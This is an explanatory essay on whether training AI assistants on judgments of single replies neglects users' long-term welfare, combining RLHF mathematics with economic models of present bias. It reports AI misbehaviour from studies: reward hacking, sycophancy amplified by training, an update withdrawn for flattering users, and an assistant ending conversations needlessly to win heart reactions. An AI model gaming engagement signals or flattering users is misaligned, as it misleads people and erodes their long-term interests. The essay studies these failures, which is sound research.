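# Rewarding AI Assistants One Reply at a Time: Do Per-Response Judgments Neglect Long-Term Consequences for Users?

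## How assistants are trained on judgments of single replies

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are large language models, programs that write text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. After its first training, on a very large body of text, a model continues documents well but answers questions unreliably. Developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training, which relies partly on people's judgments of replies. A rater reads a message and two candidate answers, picks the better answer without waiting to find out how the advice turns out, and goes on to the next pair. Critics argue that these per-response judgments produce assistants that please people at each turn but serve them badly over many turns.

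### From a choice to a training signal

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey of the statistics behind the method, gives an example from PRISM, a public collection of ratings of chatbot replies. A user asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions change, so the user should check a recent source. The rater prefers the second reply.

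Training needs a number to push upward, and a choice is not yet a number. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by pairwise contests. Let $x$ be the message together with any conversation before it, $y_w$ the winning reply and $y_l$ the losing one, and suppose that every reply has a hidden score $r(x,y)$. Then

$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

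If two replies have equal scores, each has a 50 percent chance of being preferred. A reply that scores one point higher than the other has a 73 percent chance, and one that scores two points higher has an 88 percent chance. These predictions depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to every score would not change them. One reply can therefore be preferred even when both are bad.

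The reward model is the network that computes $r$. Developers usually build it from an existing language model by replacing the final layer, which outputs words, with one that outputs a single number. They then adjust the model to maximize the probability the formula gives to the choices raters made. The trained model can then score replies that no human has read.

Reinforcement learning comes next. The assistant writes replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring replies become likelier. Because the reward model copies its raters imperfectly, hard training against it favors replies that exploit its errors, a failure known as reward hacking. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from an earlier version of the assistant:

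$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \tau\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\pi$ is the assistant's policy (the probability it gives each reply), $\rho$ is the pool of training messages, KL measures how far the policy has moved from the reference version $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

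Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same pairs of replies but does not need a separate reward model. Under the objective above, the reward for a reply equals $\tau$ times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the best policy to its probability under the reference version, plus a term that is the same for every reply to a given message. Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry formula cancels the shared term, so developers can fit the assistant directly to the recorded choices.

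### Thumbs, hearts and live tests

Users supply judgments too. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company rates each reply in training by several weighted signals. In April 2025, it released an update that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to these signals, but withdrew it within days because the model flattered and validated people too readily.

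Meta tested a similar signal, the heart emoji, which users give to about one message in a thousand. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict whether a reply would receive a heart, as described in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. They combined this prediction with rewards for helpfulness and safety, varied its weight, and tested the resulting assistants on live users. At the heaviest weight, hearts rose by 28 percent, while helpfulness scores fell by 16 percent. The assistant also began ending conversations for no reason. Users tend to leave a heart as they sign off, so a reply containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average reply to receive one. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72 to 2.8 percent, and follow-up questions fell by about half.

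Before a release, developers often run an A/B test, in which random groups of users get different versions. OpenAI compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes seven-day tests of the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Seven of eight new versions raised engagement, and the best raised a measure of engagement depth by 19.4 percent. The main reward used in training came from annotators who read the conversation so far and ranked alternative next replies by how engaging they were. The team also predicted whether a user would continue within ten minutes, but in the end used that prediction only to select training examples. An A/B test covers a longer period than a rater can judge, but it measures use, which would rise over a week whether the product was helpful or had created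 a habit the user would rather not have.

### A one-step problem

The difference between judging replies and judging what becomes of the user shows up clearly in the mathematics. Leaving out the drift penalty, the per-response objective is

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\; r(x,y).$$

An objective that followed a user through an interaction would have the general form of reinforcement learning, a sum over time:

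$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t\, u(x_t,y_t)\Big],$$

where $u$ stands for how well the user fares at step $t$ and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, discounts later steps. In the sum, the next message $x_{t+1}$ depends on the reply $y_t$. An answer changes what people believe, what they do and what they ask next, and every later term carries the effect. In the per-response objective the messages come from a fixed pool and the calculation stops at the score. Liu and colleagues give the statistical name for this simplification, a contextual bandit, after the slot machine: look at the situation, pull an arm, collect the payoff, and start afresh with an unrelated situation. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) gives the same picture of ordinary single-turn training, where the assistant writes one response to a conversation history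 from a dataset and the reward model scores that response.

The one-step form leaves out later terms, but it can take full account of earlier turns, since $x$ may include dozens of them. Raters can also factor in the future by marking a reply down because they expect it to cause trouble next week, which puts an estimate of the later terms into $r$. If those estimates were perfect, maximizing $r$ one step at a time would also maximize the sum. How serious the problem with per-response training is therefore depends on how badly raters forecast and how far ahead they would have to look.

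The nearest horizon is the rest of the same conversation. Meta's needless goodbyes did their damage there, and the developer's own logs showed it.

Scores for single replies also miss effects that build up over many conversations. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a kind and defensible answer on any one occasion. Repeated for weeks, it can delay an honest look at the situation, and single-reply scores don't capture that delay. Companies do track whether people come back. Han and colleagues found that a ten-point higher share of hearts on a user's first day was associated with 8 percent higher odds of still being active in the second week. But the user seeking reassurance also keeps coming back, so returning does not by itself show that the replies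 helped.

The outcomes furthest from a single reply are those after the conversation ends, such as whether the user sent the message, took the job or learned the material. Developers see almost none of these unless the user comes back and tells the assistant. In *Who's in Charge?*, an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found users who had done this. They had sent partners or relatives messages that the assistant drafted, and wrote afterwards that "it wasn't me".

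### What else shapes an assistant

RLHF is only one part of an assistant's training. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) documents a complete post-training recipe from Amazon in eight stages. The model first imitates nine million example conversations and tasks. Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code follows, with programs to check the answers, and then a stage in which another language model grades how well replies follow instructions. Three stages teach the use of tools. RLHF comes last because its reward is the easiest to game and the team wanted to keep the model's exposure to it short. The team used a public reward model and commissioned no new human labels. This last stage raised the model's win rate in creative writing from 38.6 to 53.0 percent and changed the instruction-following and mathematics scores the team monitored by at most 1.3 points.

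Preference rewards are therefore used mainly for open-ended replies, where no program can check the answer. These include personal advice and emotional support, so the critics' worry still applies even though RLHF makes up a shrinking share of training.

Written principles now shape open-ended replies as well. OpenAI has its Model Spec and Anthropic has its constitution for Claude. Sharma and colleagues report that developers often generate training data from such documents, though human feedback "continues to play a central role". In other cases a language model replaces the human rater. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a trained judge compares each of several replies to one prompt with the next, and the last with the first. This changes the judge, but the unit of judgment is still the single reply. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point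 about Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training models to follow explicit principles, which still generally evaluates outputs in isolation.

Tool use is an exception. In Amazon's tool-use stages, the model is rewarded at the end of a whole episode, which sometimes includes an exchange with a simulated user (a language model playing the customer). This works because tasks such as refunds and software repairs have an end result that a grader can check.

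### The argument and its premises

In a November 2026 paper, Denton and colleagues at Google call the problem that critics describe "alignment myopia", meaning a narrow focus on immediate preferences with too little attention to longer-term consequences. The paper surveys four areas of well-being and contrasts immediate benefits to users with costs that may come later. Users who put in less mental effort now may end up with weaker skills. Companionship that requires nothing in return may make human company seem like hard work, and constant soothing may lead to emotional dependence. People who gain confidence from an assistant's guidance may come to trust their own judgment less. Some costs affect groups, such as when many writers converge on the same ideas.

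Denton and colleagues caution that alignment is "only one intervention point amidst many" and that the behavior it rewards is not the only cause of the harms they list. Their evidence comes from other people's studies of AI use. A study in which professionals lose expertise over a year of working with AI can show how that use affected them, but not that preference labels were responsible, because an assistant trained in some other way might have had the same effect.

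Anderson and colleagues make a narrower claim in their August 2026 position paper. They consider immediate preference a reasonable target for coding, summarization and retrieval, but object to it when people seek help with relationships, habits and hard decisions. They want providers to offer at least one opt-in mode that is optimized and evaluated for long-term well-being, in which users choose whether the assistant should carry out their requests, reason with them or challenge them. They answer the charge of paternalism by saying that users could always overrule the assistant, though they grant that defaults and labels would still steer people. They also reject changing only the interface, because they think the model's training would continue to counteract it. The strength of that argument depends on how strongly training actually pushes models toward approval.

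Behind both papers stands an argument with four premises:

1. People judge replies before the consequences show.
2. Their judgments diverge systematically from what serves the user.
3. Training amplifies the divergence.
4. The harm accumulates, and nothing corrects it.

The first premise comes close to describing the training procedure. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Sproul and colleagues, 2026) traces that procedure from early experiments with quick pairwise comparisons to current pipelines, and warns that such labels can mislead when consequences come late. But early judgment does little harm by itself, because random errors in raters' guesses about the future would largely cancel out over many thousands of comparisons. Only a consistent bias reaches the reward model, so the argument depends heavily on the second premise.

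Some evidence that user ratings can neglect long-term consequences comes from Sharma and colleagues, who classified more than 500,000 interactions that Claude users had rated. They flagged those in which a user might form false beliefs, hand over a moral judgment or let the assistant script a personal decision. All three kinds had a larger share of thumbs-up than the average interaction. The share was well below average where the transcript showed that the user had already acted on the assistant's words, often with regret, but above average where it showed that the user had come to believe something false. Ratings were therefore lower where users could see the harm. However, people chose whether to rate, they rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply. Severe cases were also rare, with the most common severe kind occurring in fewer than one in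 a thousand conversations.

For the third premise there is a proof, with conditions attached. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study replies that endorse a user's false belief, one form of sycophancy (agreement or flattery beyond what the facts or the user's interests warrant). If $p$ is the share of such replies before training and $\Delta$ is their average reward minus that of replies that correct the user, then under light training

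$$\text{change in } p \;\approx\; \beta\, p\,(1-p)\,\Delta,$$

where $\beta$, the pressure of training, is the inverse of the $\tau$ above. Everything turns on the sign of $\Delta$. If raters lean toward agreement, training makes agreement more common; if they lean toward correction, the same training makes it rarer. A model that almost never agrees with falsehoods to begin with hardly moves, because $p(1-p)$ is then close to zero.

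To test whether reward models favor agreement in practice, the team added wrong beliefs to factual questions, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with public reward models. Agreement scored higher on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of several replies raised sycophancy on those prompts and lowered it on the others. The proof assumes unlimited preference data and perfect optimization, which no real pipeline has. Sharma and colleagues ran a related test with a preference model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, on 360 artificial prompts written to invite disempowering answers. Choosing the best of up to 32 replies did not much change how common such answers were. Optimization can therefore amplify sycophancy, but the effect depends on the prompt and the reward model, and a bias in raw thumbs-up data may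 not survive the rest of the pipeline.

The fourth premise is the hardest to test. Faults that anyone can see in a single reply do get corrected, as OpenAI's withdrawn update shows, but slow harm is harder to fix. Anderson and colleagues describe this as a credit assignment problem. When a user feels regret weeks later, it is hard to tell which of a hundred replies contributed to it, so training relies on signals that are plentiful and immediate. Denton and colleagues add that AI is one of many influences on people, and that diary studies and panels are difficult to run at scale. They also note that findings from these studies usually arrive after a model is finished and rarely reach the people who set its training objectives. They point to recommender systems, the software that picks videos and posts, as another example. Platforms using these systems moved from optimizing for clicks to optimizing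 for long-term retention, but retention can rise along with addiction.

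## Present bias, naive and sophisticated planning, and dynamic consistency

Raters' errors damage training only if they are consistently biased in one direction. Economists have studied one such bias for seventy years. People give extra weight to what they feel now, and often expect to behave better next time. The economists' theory makes exact predictions, some of them surprising. For example, a person who knows about this bias can end up worse off than one who doesn't.

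### Steady discounting and the extra weight on now

Economists usually assume that people discount the future at a steady rate. Let $u_\tau$ be a person's utility in period $\tau$, meaning how good or bad that period is for them. In period $t$, such a person values everything from then on as

$$U_t = \sum_{\tau=t}^{T} \delta^{\tau-t}\,u_\tau, \qquad 0<\delta\le 1.$$

If $\delta$ is 0.9, each further period of waiting removes a tenth of the remaining value, however far off that period is. Economists call this exponential discounting. People who discount this way can be very impatient, but because this fraction is constant, someone who in January prefers one free day in June to two in July will still prefer the one day when June arrives.

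That person is dynamically consistent: when the time comes, they choose what they earlier planned to choose for that situation. Hu and Zhou (2024), in *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems*, give a formal version. Write $a_t(s,h)$ for the action that the best plan made at time $t$ prescribes for time $s$ if circumstances $h$ have come about. Preferences are consistent if

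$$a_t(s,h) = a_{t'}(s,h) \quad \text{for all } t<t'\le s.$$

A plan can depend on circumstances. Someone who plans to walk to work unless it rains, and takes the bus when it rains, has kept to the plan.

People's preferences are often dynamically inconsistent. In *Doing It Now or Later*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999) give the example of choosing between seven hours of unpleasant work on April 1 and eight hours on April 15. They suggest that almost anyone asked in February would choose the seven hours, but that on the morning of April 1 most people would put the work off. A constant discount rate can't produce this switch, because the two dates are two weeks apart whenever people are asked.

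The beta-delta model produces it by adding one number:

$$U_t = u_t + \beta \sum_{\tau=t+1}^{T} \delta^{\tau-t}\,u_\tau, \qquad 0<\beta\le 1.$$

When $\beta$ is below 1, it shrinks the weight of everything in the future relative to the present, and the formula describes present bias. At $\beta = 1$ the formula reduces to exponential discounting. Take $\beta = 0.8$ and $\delta = 1$, and count each hour of work as $-1$. In February both dates lie in the future, so the seven hours count as $-5.6$ and the eight as $-6.4$, and April 1 looks better. On April 1 the seven hours count in full, as $-7$, while the eight still count as $-6.4$, so waiting looks better.

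According to the history in *Present Bias* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2015), Robert Strotz analyzed inconsistent preferences in general in 1956, Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak used the two-parameter formula in 1968, and David Laibson's 1994 dissertation made it popular. Meanwhile, psychologists working with animals had proposed a hyperbolic curve, which multiplies the value of a reward $x$ periods away by $1/(1+kx)$ and also falls steeply at first. O'Donoghue and Rabin came to favor the simpler, two-parameter formula because they think nearly all the inconsistency arises in choices between now and later, though they concede that little evidence compares the two directly.

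### Ten nights of homework

Suppose a student has homework on each of ten nights before an exam and a chatbot to help with it. A finished answer is worth 6 that night because it saves effort, but it lowers the exam payoff by 8 because the student has learned nothing. A hint is worth 1 that night and does not lower the exam payoff. Let $\delta = 1$, meaning no ordinary discounting, and $\beta = 0.5$.

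| | Finished answer | Hint |
|---|---|---|
| Tonight's choice, seen tonight | $6 - 0.5\times 8 = 2$ | $1$ |
| Tomorrow's choice, seen tonight | $0.5\times(6-8) = -1$ | $0.5\times 1 = 0.5$ |
| Any night, without the bias | $6-8=-2$ | $1$ |

The student wants the answer tonight and a hint tomorrow. The next night, the first row applies again, so the student wants the answer again. Without present bias, ten answers have a total value of $-20$ and ten hints $+10$.

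A naive planner has present bias but expects to keep to today's plan. The naive student takes the answer on the first night and intends to use hints from the second night on. The same thing happens each night after that, so the student reaches the exam without having used a hint.

A sophisticated planner has the same bias but predicts its effects correctly. The sophisticated student also takes ten answers, because tonight's choice does not affect tomorrow's, and so predicting tomorrow's lapse does not make tonight's hint more attractive.

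The two students differ once the chatbot offers a lock, a setting that blocks finished answers on the following night. Such a lock is a commitment, a restriction people accept now to limit their own later choices. It raises the value of tomorrow from $-1$ to $0.5$ for the sophisticated student, who would therefore give up as much as 1.5 tonight to get it. Locking all nine remaining nights would be worth 13.5. The sophisticated student would rather leave tonight unlocked, since a lock would replace an option worth 2 with one worth 1. The naive student sees no reason to give up anything for a lock because they have already decided to use hints tomorrow.

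Dynamic consistency therefore does not guarantee good choices. The sophisticated student predicts taking ten answers and then does so, which Hu and Zhou call consistent planning. The student's preferences still conflict, because each night the student wishes the later choices would be different. Hu and Zhou also describe a pre-committed planner, who fixes the whole plan at the start and cannot change it. In the homework example, that student would take one answer and then nine hints, for an unbiased total of 7.

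These totals measure how well things went by the student's long-run view, where $\beta = 1$. O'Donoghue and Rabin defend that choice, but there is a separate dispute over which of a person's conflicting views should have authority.

### Other reasons to take the answer

A student who takes the finished answer may be impatient rather than present-biased. If steady discounting halved the exam's weight at the time of tonight's homework, the answer would again win by 2 to 1. But steady discounting shrinks both options by the same fraction when the student considers them a day earlier, so their order stays the same. The impatient student would therefore have planned to take the answer and would have no use for a lock.

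Steady discounting also cannot explain more than slight impatience over short delays. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015) consider someone who cares 1 percent more about today than about tomorrow. If that rate held every day, the same day next year would carry a weight of $0.99^{365}$, or about 0.026, and the person would care roughly forty times as much about today. Because nobody discounts the future that steeply, O'Donoghue and Rabin count any noticeable preference for today over tomorrow as evidence of present bias.

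A student might also choose the answer out of ignorance. If the student wrongly believes that the answer's harm at the exam will be only 3, they value the answer at 3 and the hint at 1, and plan to take the answer tomorrow too. Telling this student the true harm would change their choice, but it wouldn't affect the present-biased student, who already knows it.

Choices alone may not separate the two explanations. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) describe two people who would both like to eat at a vegetarian café. Alice takes the shortest route, which passes a donut shop, and ends up eating there. Beth foresees the temptation and takes a longer route. An observer who sees only Beth's route might reasonably think she is heading for a noodle shop and does not know it has closed. This ambiguity also makes it harder to infer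 what people want from what they choose.

Sharma and colleagues found high approval in conversations that left users with false beliefs. If those users did not know the beliefs were false, ignorance is enough to explain their ratings without present bias. Present bias also requires that the person judging gets the immediate benefit. A user who has just been spared an evening's work gets it, but a paid annotator comparing two replies to a stranger's homework question does not. If the annotator neglects the student's exam, the cause must be something else, such as inattention or a wrong guess about the consequences.

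Tastes and circumstances can also change. A student who drops the course halfway through has good reason to abandon the plan to use hints. This complicates experiments, which usually test for present bias by asking people to make a plan and later letting them revise it. *Estimating present bias and sophistication over effort and money* (Cerrone, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) discusses a result by Strack and Taubinsky, who showed that the same revisions can come from present bias or from something people learned in the meantime about their preferences or constraints. Researchers can separate the two causes by asking people to put amounts of money on the trade-offs.

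People also misjudge what they will want. *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) studied 100 participants over seven weeks and found that people who had just finished a batch of dull work wanted 4 to 12 percent less future work than people asked before starting. Economists call this projection bias, meaning that people's current feelings influence their predictions of later ones.

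Habit formation means that past choices change today's payoffs. The homework example has no habit formation, since the payoffs are the same on the tenth night as on the first. If it did, a week of finished answers might leave the student so far behind that a hint is useless, and the hint's value might drop from 1 to $-1$. A person without present bias could foresee this and plan for it. In O'Donoghue and Rabin's model, today's utility can depend on past consumption whatever the value of $\beta$. Present bias can also lead someone to start a habit that then makes stopping harder.

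### When self-knowledge makes things worse

Foresight without a lock made no difference on the homework nights, but it does change behavior when a person must do something exactly once and can only choose when. O'Donoghue and Rabin's 1999 paper has two such cases, both using the same numbers. A cinema shows a mediocre film this Saturday (worth 3), a good one next Saturday (5), a great one the week after (8) and the best one in the last week (13). Again, $\beta = 0.5$ and $\delta = 1$.

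In the first case, a person must write a report on one of the four Saturdays and miss that day's film. The loss is immediate, and the reward comes later and is the same whichever Saturday the person chooses. In the second case, the person has a coupon for one film and cannot afford another. The reward is the film itself, so it is immediate.

| Planner | Writes the report | Uses the coupon |
|---|---|---|
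| No present bias | Saturday 1, missing a film worth 3 | Saturday 4, seeing a film worth 13 |
| Naive | Saturday 4, missing a film worth 13 | Saturday 3, seeing a film worth 8 |
| Sophisticated | Saturday 2, missing a film worth 5 | Saturday 1, seeing a film worth 3 |

The naive planner puts off the report because missing the mediocre film today means a loss of 3, while missing the good one next week seems like a loss of half of 5, or 2.5. A week later the comparison is 5 against 4, and the week after that it is 8 against 6.5. Each delay seems to make the loss slightly smaller, but the person ends up missing the best film.

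The sophisticated planner reasons backward. On the third Saturday they would put the report off, because writing it then would mean losing 8, while missing the last film would feel like a loss of only 6.5. Waiting on the second Saturday would therefore mean missing the last film, so they would write the report then and lose 5 instead of 6.5. Knowing this, they put the report off on the first Saturday and write it on the second.

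In the coupon example, reasoning backward leaves the sophisticated planner worse off than the naive one. On the third Saturday, the sophisticated planner would choose the great film, worth 8 now, over the best film, which counts as only 6.5 because future films are discounted by half. Foreseeing this, the planner would choose the good film on the second Saturday, since it is worth 5 now and the great film counts as 4. Foreseeing that too, the planner sees the mediocre film on the first Saturday, since it is worth 3 now and the good film counts as 2.5. The naive planner wrongly expects to hold out for the best film, so waits until the third Saturday and sees the great film, which is worth 5 more than the mediocre one.

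Foresight can also make people act too early. In a third case, someone must write a paper on Friday, Saturday or Sunday and will miss that day's sports broadcast. The later rewards for the three days are 12, 18 and 18, and the immediate costs are 3, 8 and 13. Saturday is best in the long run, with a net value of 10. Sophisticated planners know that on Saturday they would put the paper off until Sunday, so they write it on Friday for a net value of 9. O'Donoghue and Rabin call this preemptive overcontrol.

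They also prove, more generally, that when costs are immediate, even a tiny present bias can badly hurt naive people, because their delays add up, but does little harm to sophisticated ones. When rewards are immediate, a tiny bias can badly hurt sophisticated people but does little harm to naive ones.

People can learn about their own bias from experience. Hu and Zhou model a naive planner who faces the same problem repeatedly and expects to do what they did in the last round. With $T$ periods, the naive plan becomes the sophisticated one after at most $T-1$ rounds. Both cinema cases take two rounds. With the report, one round of experience makes the person so pessimistic about later Saturdays that they write it on the first, which is the best outcome. After a second round, they realize that they can delay once without delaying again, so they do. With the coupon, better self-knowledge makes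 their choices steadily worse. The value of the film they see falls from 8 to 5 and then to 3, and only a commitment would help.

Using a chatbot for homework has immediate rewards, but the student chooses separately on each of the ten nights, so expecting a lapse tomorrow does not weaken tonight's resolve. If hints helped only when used every night, however, a sophisticated student who foresaw giving in on the ninth night would have no reason to start.

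### How much a biased planner can lose

These examples involve a few steps and convenient numbers. In *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias*, Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan (2016) ask how bad the result can be in a task with any number of steps. They draw the task as a graph. Each node is a state the person can be in, each arrow is an action with a cost, and no path loops back on itself. The person has to get from a start node to a goal at the lowest total cost.

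A number $b > 1$ represents present bias. At every node, the person multiplies the costs of the arrows leaving that node by $b$ and leaves later costs unchanged. This is the beta-delta model with $\delta = 1$ and $b = 1/\beta$, so $\beta = 0.5$ gives $b = 2$. A naive planner assumes they will follow the lowest-cost path from the next node onward. A sophisticated planner works out which path their biased later selves will actually take.

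A sophisticated planner never pays more than $b$ times the cost of the cheapest path, however large the graph. The reason is short. Let $S(v)$ be what the sophisticated planner really pays from node $v$ to the goal, let $C(v)$ be the cost of the cheapest path, and let $c(v,w)$ be the cost of the arrow from $v$ to $w$. Suppose the cheapest path goes next to $w$, but the planner goes to $u$. They chose $u$ because it looked at least as cheap:

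$$b\,c(v,u) + S(u) \;\le\; b\,c(v,w) + S(w).$$

The real cost, $S(v) = c(v,u) + S(u)$, is no greater than the left side. If the planner's cost from $w$ is at most $b$ times the minimum, the right side is at most $b\,c(v,w) + b\,C(w)$, which equals $b\,C(v)$. The bound then holds at every node by induction backward from the goal.

The naive planner's loss has no such limit. Suppose a job costs 1 today, the cost rises by 50% with each day of delay, and $b = 2$. Doing the job today feels like a cost of 2, and doing it tomorrow feels like 1.5, so the naive planner waits. The planner makes the same choice every day until the deadline. After ten delays the job costs $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 times the original cost. In general, the loss can grow exponentially with the size of the graph.

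The homework example fits the same framework if a hint takes 5 units of effort on the night and an answer adds 8 units at the exam. Ten answers then add 80 units and ten hints take 50, a ratio of 1.6, which is within the limit of 2. Both students stay within the limit because the nights are independent and delay does not make the next hint harder.

Most people are probably somewhere between naive and sophisticated, so Kleinberg and colleagues also studied planners who know that they are biased but misjudge by how much. Someone who believes the bias is $b'$ when it is really a smaller $b$ expends at most $b'$ times the minimum effort, so a slight overestimate does little harm even in the worst case. Someone who underestimates the bias, even slightly, can do as badly as a fully naive planner.

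When the aim is to collect rewards rather than avoid costs, the guarantees reverse, as they did in the coupon example. A naive planner always collects at least $1/b$ of the best possible total, while a sophisticated one may collect an exponentially small share. Kleinberg and colleagues model commitments as deleting arrows, which makes some later actions unavailable, and prove that deleting a small, well-chosen fraction of the arrows improves the worst-case guarantee exponentially.

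Increasing the reward for reaching a goal can stop a sophisticated planner from starting. The larger reward can make a later self willing to take a route that requires a lot of effort. The earlier self foresees this and decides not to start.

All these bounds are for the worst possible task, so we can't tell from them how much people lose on ordinary tasks. That loss depends on how strong people's bias is and how aware they are of it.

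### How strong the bias is in people

For decades, experimenters measured present bias by offering people a choice between money now and more money later. O'Donoghue and Rabin's 2015 review explains why that is a poor test. Present bias concerns when people feel something, which need not be when they receive money. Someone paid today can spend the money next month, and someone due to be paid next month can often borrow until then. Unless people are short of cash, such choices mostly reflect the interest rates available to them.

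Work is harder to shift between dates. In *Working Over Time*, Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013) recruited 102 people at Berkeley for a seven-week experiment. Participants transcribed blurry Greek letters and completed rows in Tetris, at a little under a minute per task. In the first week they divided tasks between the second and third weeks at various exchange rates, so that one task fewer in the second week might mean half a task or one and a half tasks more in the third. In the second week, with the work now due, they made the same choices again. The computer picked one decision from the two rounds to be carried out. Everyone who finished received 100 dollars at the end, so their choices about when to work did not affect their pay.

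When planning ahead, participants assigned an average of 26.6 tasks to the second week. On the day itself they assigned 24.1, about 9 percent fewer. The estimated $\beta$ was 0.89 for work and 0.97 for money, which was tested in parallel with the same people. A narrower comparison put the estimate for money at 0.99, which could not be distinguished from 1, the value for no present bias. Participants varied widely. While 56 percent were present-biased about work, 29 percent took on more work on the day than they had planned.

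Later studies agree that present bias differs between money and other rewards, but disagree on how much. Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2025), in *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, pooled 86 studies and estimated $\beta$ at 0.94 for money and 0.75 (give or take about 0.11) for everything else. The bias was weaker for work than for things people consume. Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2019), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets*, collected 220 estimates from experiments in which people split a budget between two dates. They also found present bias on average and a difference between money and other rewards, but the difference shrank after they corrected for researchers' tendency to report more striking results.

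Chatbots mostly save people effort or make them feel better, so the estimates for work and consumption are more relevant. However, researchers in these experiments usually carry out only one of many decisions, chosen at random, so participants cannot be sure that any given choice will count. Reddinger (2025) had workers divide thirty to fifty minutes of tasks between two weeks and found far greater present bias when their choice was certain to be carried out. A chatbot's answer is certain to arrive, and within seconds, so laboratory estimates may understate present bias in chatbot use.

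Imai and colleagues also mention an experiment by Augenblick in which a delay of a few hours substantially reduced present bias. If that holds for chatbots, a thumbs-up given as the answer appears comes when the bias is strongest, and an opinion given the next morning may be less affected.

Researchers disagree more about naivety. Studies often measure it by asking people to predict how much work they will choose to do on a later day, then comparing the prediction with their actual choice. Augenblick and Rabin estimated $\beta$ at 0.83 and concluded that participants understood only 9 to 18 percent of their own bias. Fedyk (2024), in *Asymmetric Naïveté*, found a $\beta$ of 0.82 in an online experiment. Participants predicted their own behavior as though their $\beta$ were 1.03, which amounts to full naivety, but predicted other people's as though it were 0.87, which is close to the estimated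 value.

Cerrone and colleagues found much more self-awareness than the earlier experiments had. Over three days, their online participants chose 14 percent fewer tasks for the same day than for a later one, and predicted a gap of 10 percent. The estimates of $\beta$ for work ranged from 0.70 to 0.79, and participants' predictions implied values from 0.80 to 0.88. By these estimates, participants were aware of more than half of their bias, although most versions of the analysis could not rule out full naivety. The earlier experiments had assumed that bias and self-awareness are the same for money as for work. When Cerrone and colleagues made that assumption with their own data, participants looked more self-aware, so the assumption probably does not explain why the earlier experiments found so little self-awareness.

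Weak demand for commitment is consistent with at least some naivety. In the Berkeley experiment, 59 percent of participants chose to make their earlier plan more likely to count when this was free, and those who chose it were the ones who had shown present bias. But participants as a group would not pay for it, whereas the sophisticated student in the homework example would have given up 1.5 units for a single night's lock. However, demand for commitment is an imperfect measure of self-knowledge. O'Donoghue and Rabin point out that someone who keeps buying small packets of snacks may be guarding against overeating, or may wrongly expect each time not to want many. Cerrone and colleagues cite an experiment by Carrera and coauthors in which making people more aware of their bias reduced their demand for commitment.

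By these estimates, the homework student is unusually biased. The finished answer beats the hint by 5 units that night, so the student takes it against their own long-run interest only when the exam cost is between 5 and $5/\beta$. With $\beta = 0.5$, the upper limit is 10, so the range includes the example's cost of 8. With the pooled estimate of 0.75, the limit is about 6.7, and a student facing a cost of 8 would ask for the hint. An average present bias therefore leads people who know the costs to accept only slightly bad trades, here losing at most 1.7 units a night. But a naive student can repeat that loss on all ten nights, each time expecting to stop the next day.

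## When judging one reply at a time is enough, and when it fails

Present bias requires someone who benefits now and is worse off later, but critics of per-response judgments often use the idea more loosely. Denton and colleagues trace alignment myopia both to people's preferences, which they describe as "often biased toward immediate satisfaction", and to training methods that rely on short-term signals. The user who rates their own chat, the paid rater, the model, and the developer who reads A/B test results could each be short-sighted for different reasons, so a remedy for one may not help with another.

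### Whose short-sightedness?

Only the user fits the economists' definition. Choosing a finished answer over a hint fits it better than giving a thumbs-up does, because the user clicks after the answer has arrived and the click doesn't change it. But the student's relief may still influence the rating, since the exam is weeks away.

A paid rater has no stake in the student's homework, and whether the rater is wrong to ignore the exam depends on the rater's role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Raters may extend the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time for, provide independent evidence about some fact, or have authority to decide how the system behaves because they represent the public. If the designers care only about tonight's homework, a rater who stands in for them should ignore the exam too, and the short-term focus comes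 from the designers. A rater who provides evidence about what helps students should know something about learning, so a developer would want teachers. Raters with authority could decide for themselves how much exams matter.

Developers often check raters by measuring how well they agree with one another. Raters who all overlook the exam would pass that check.

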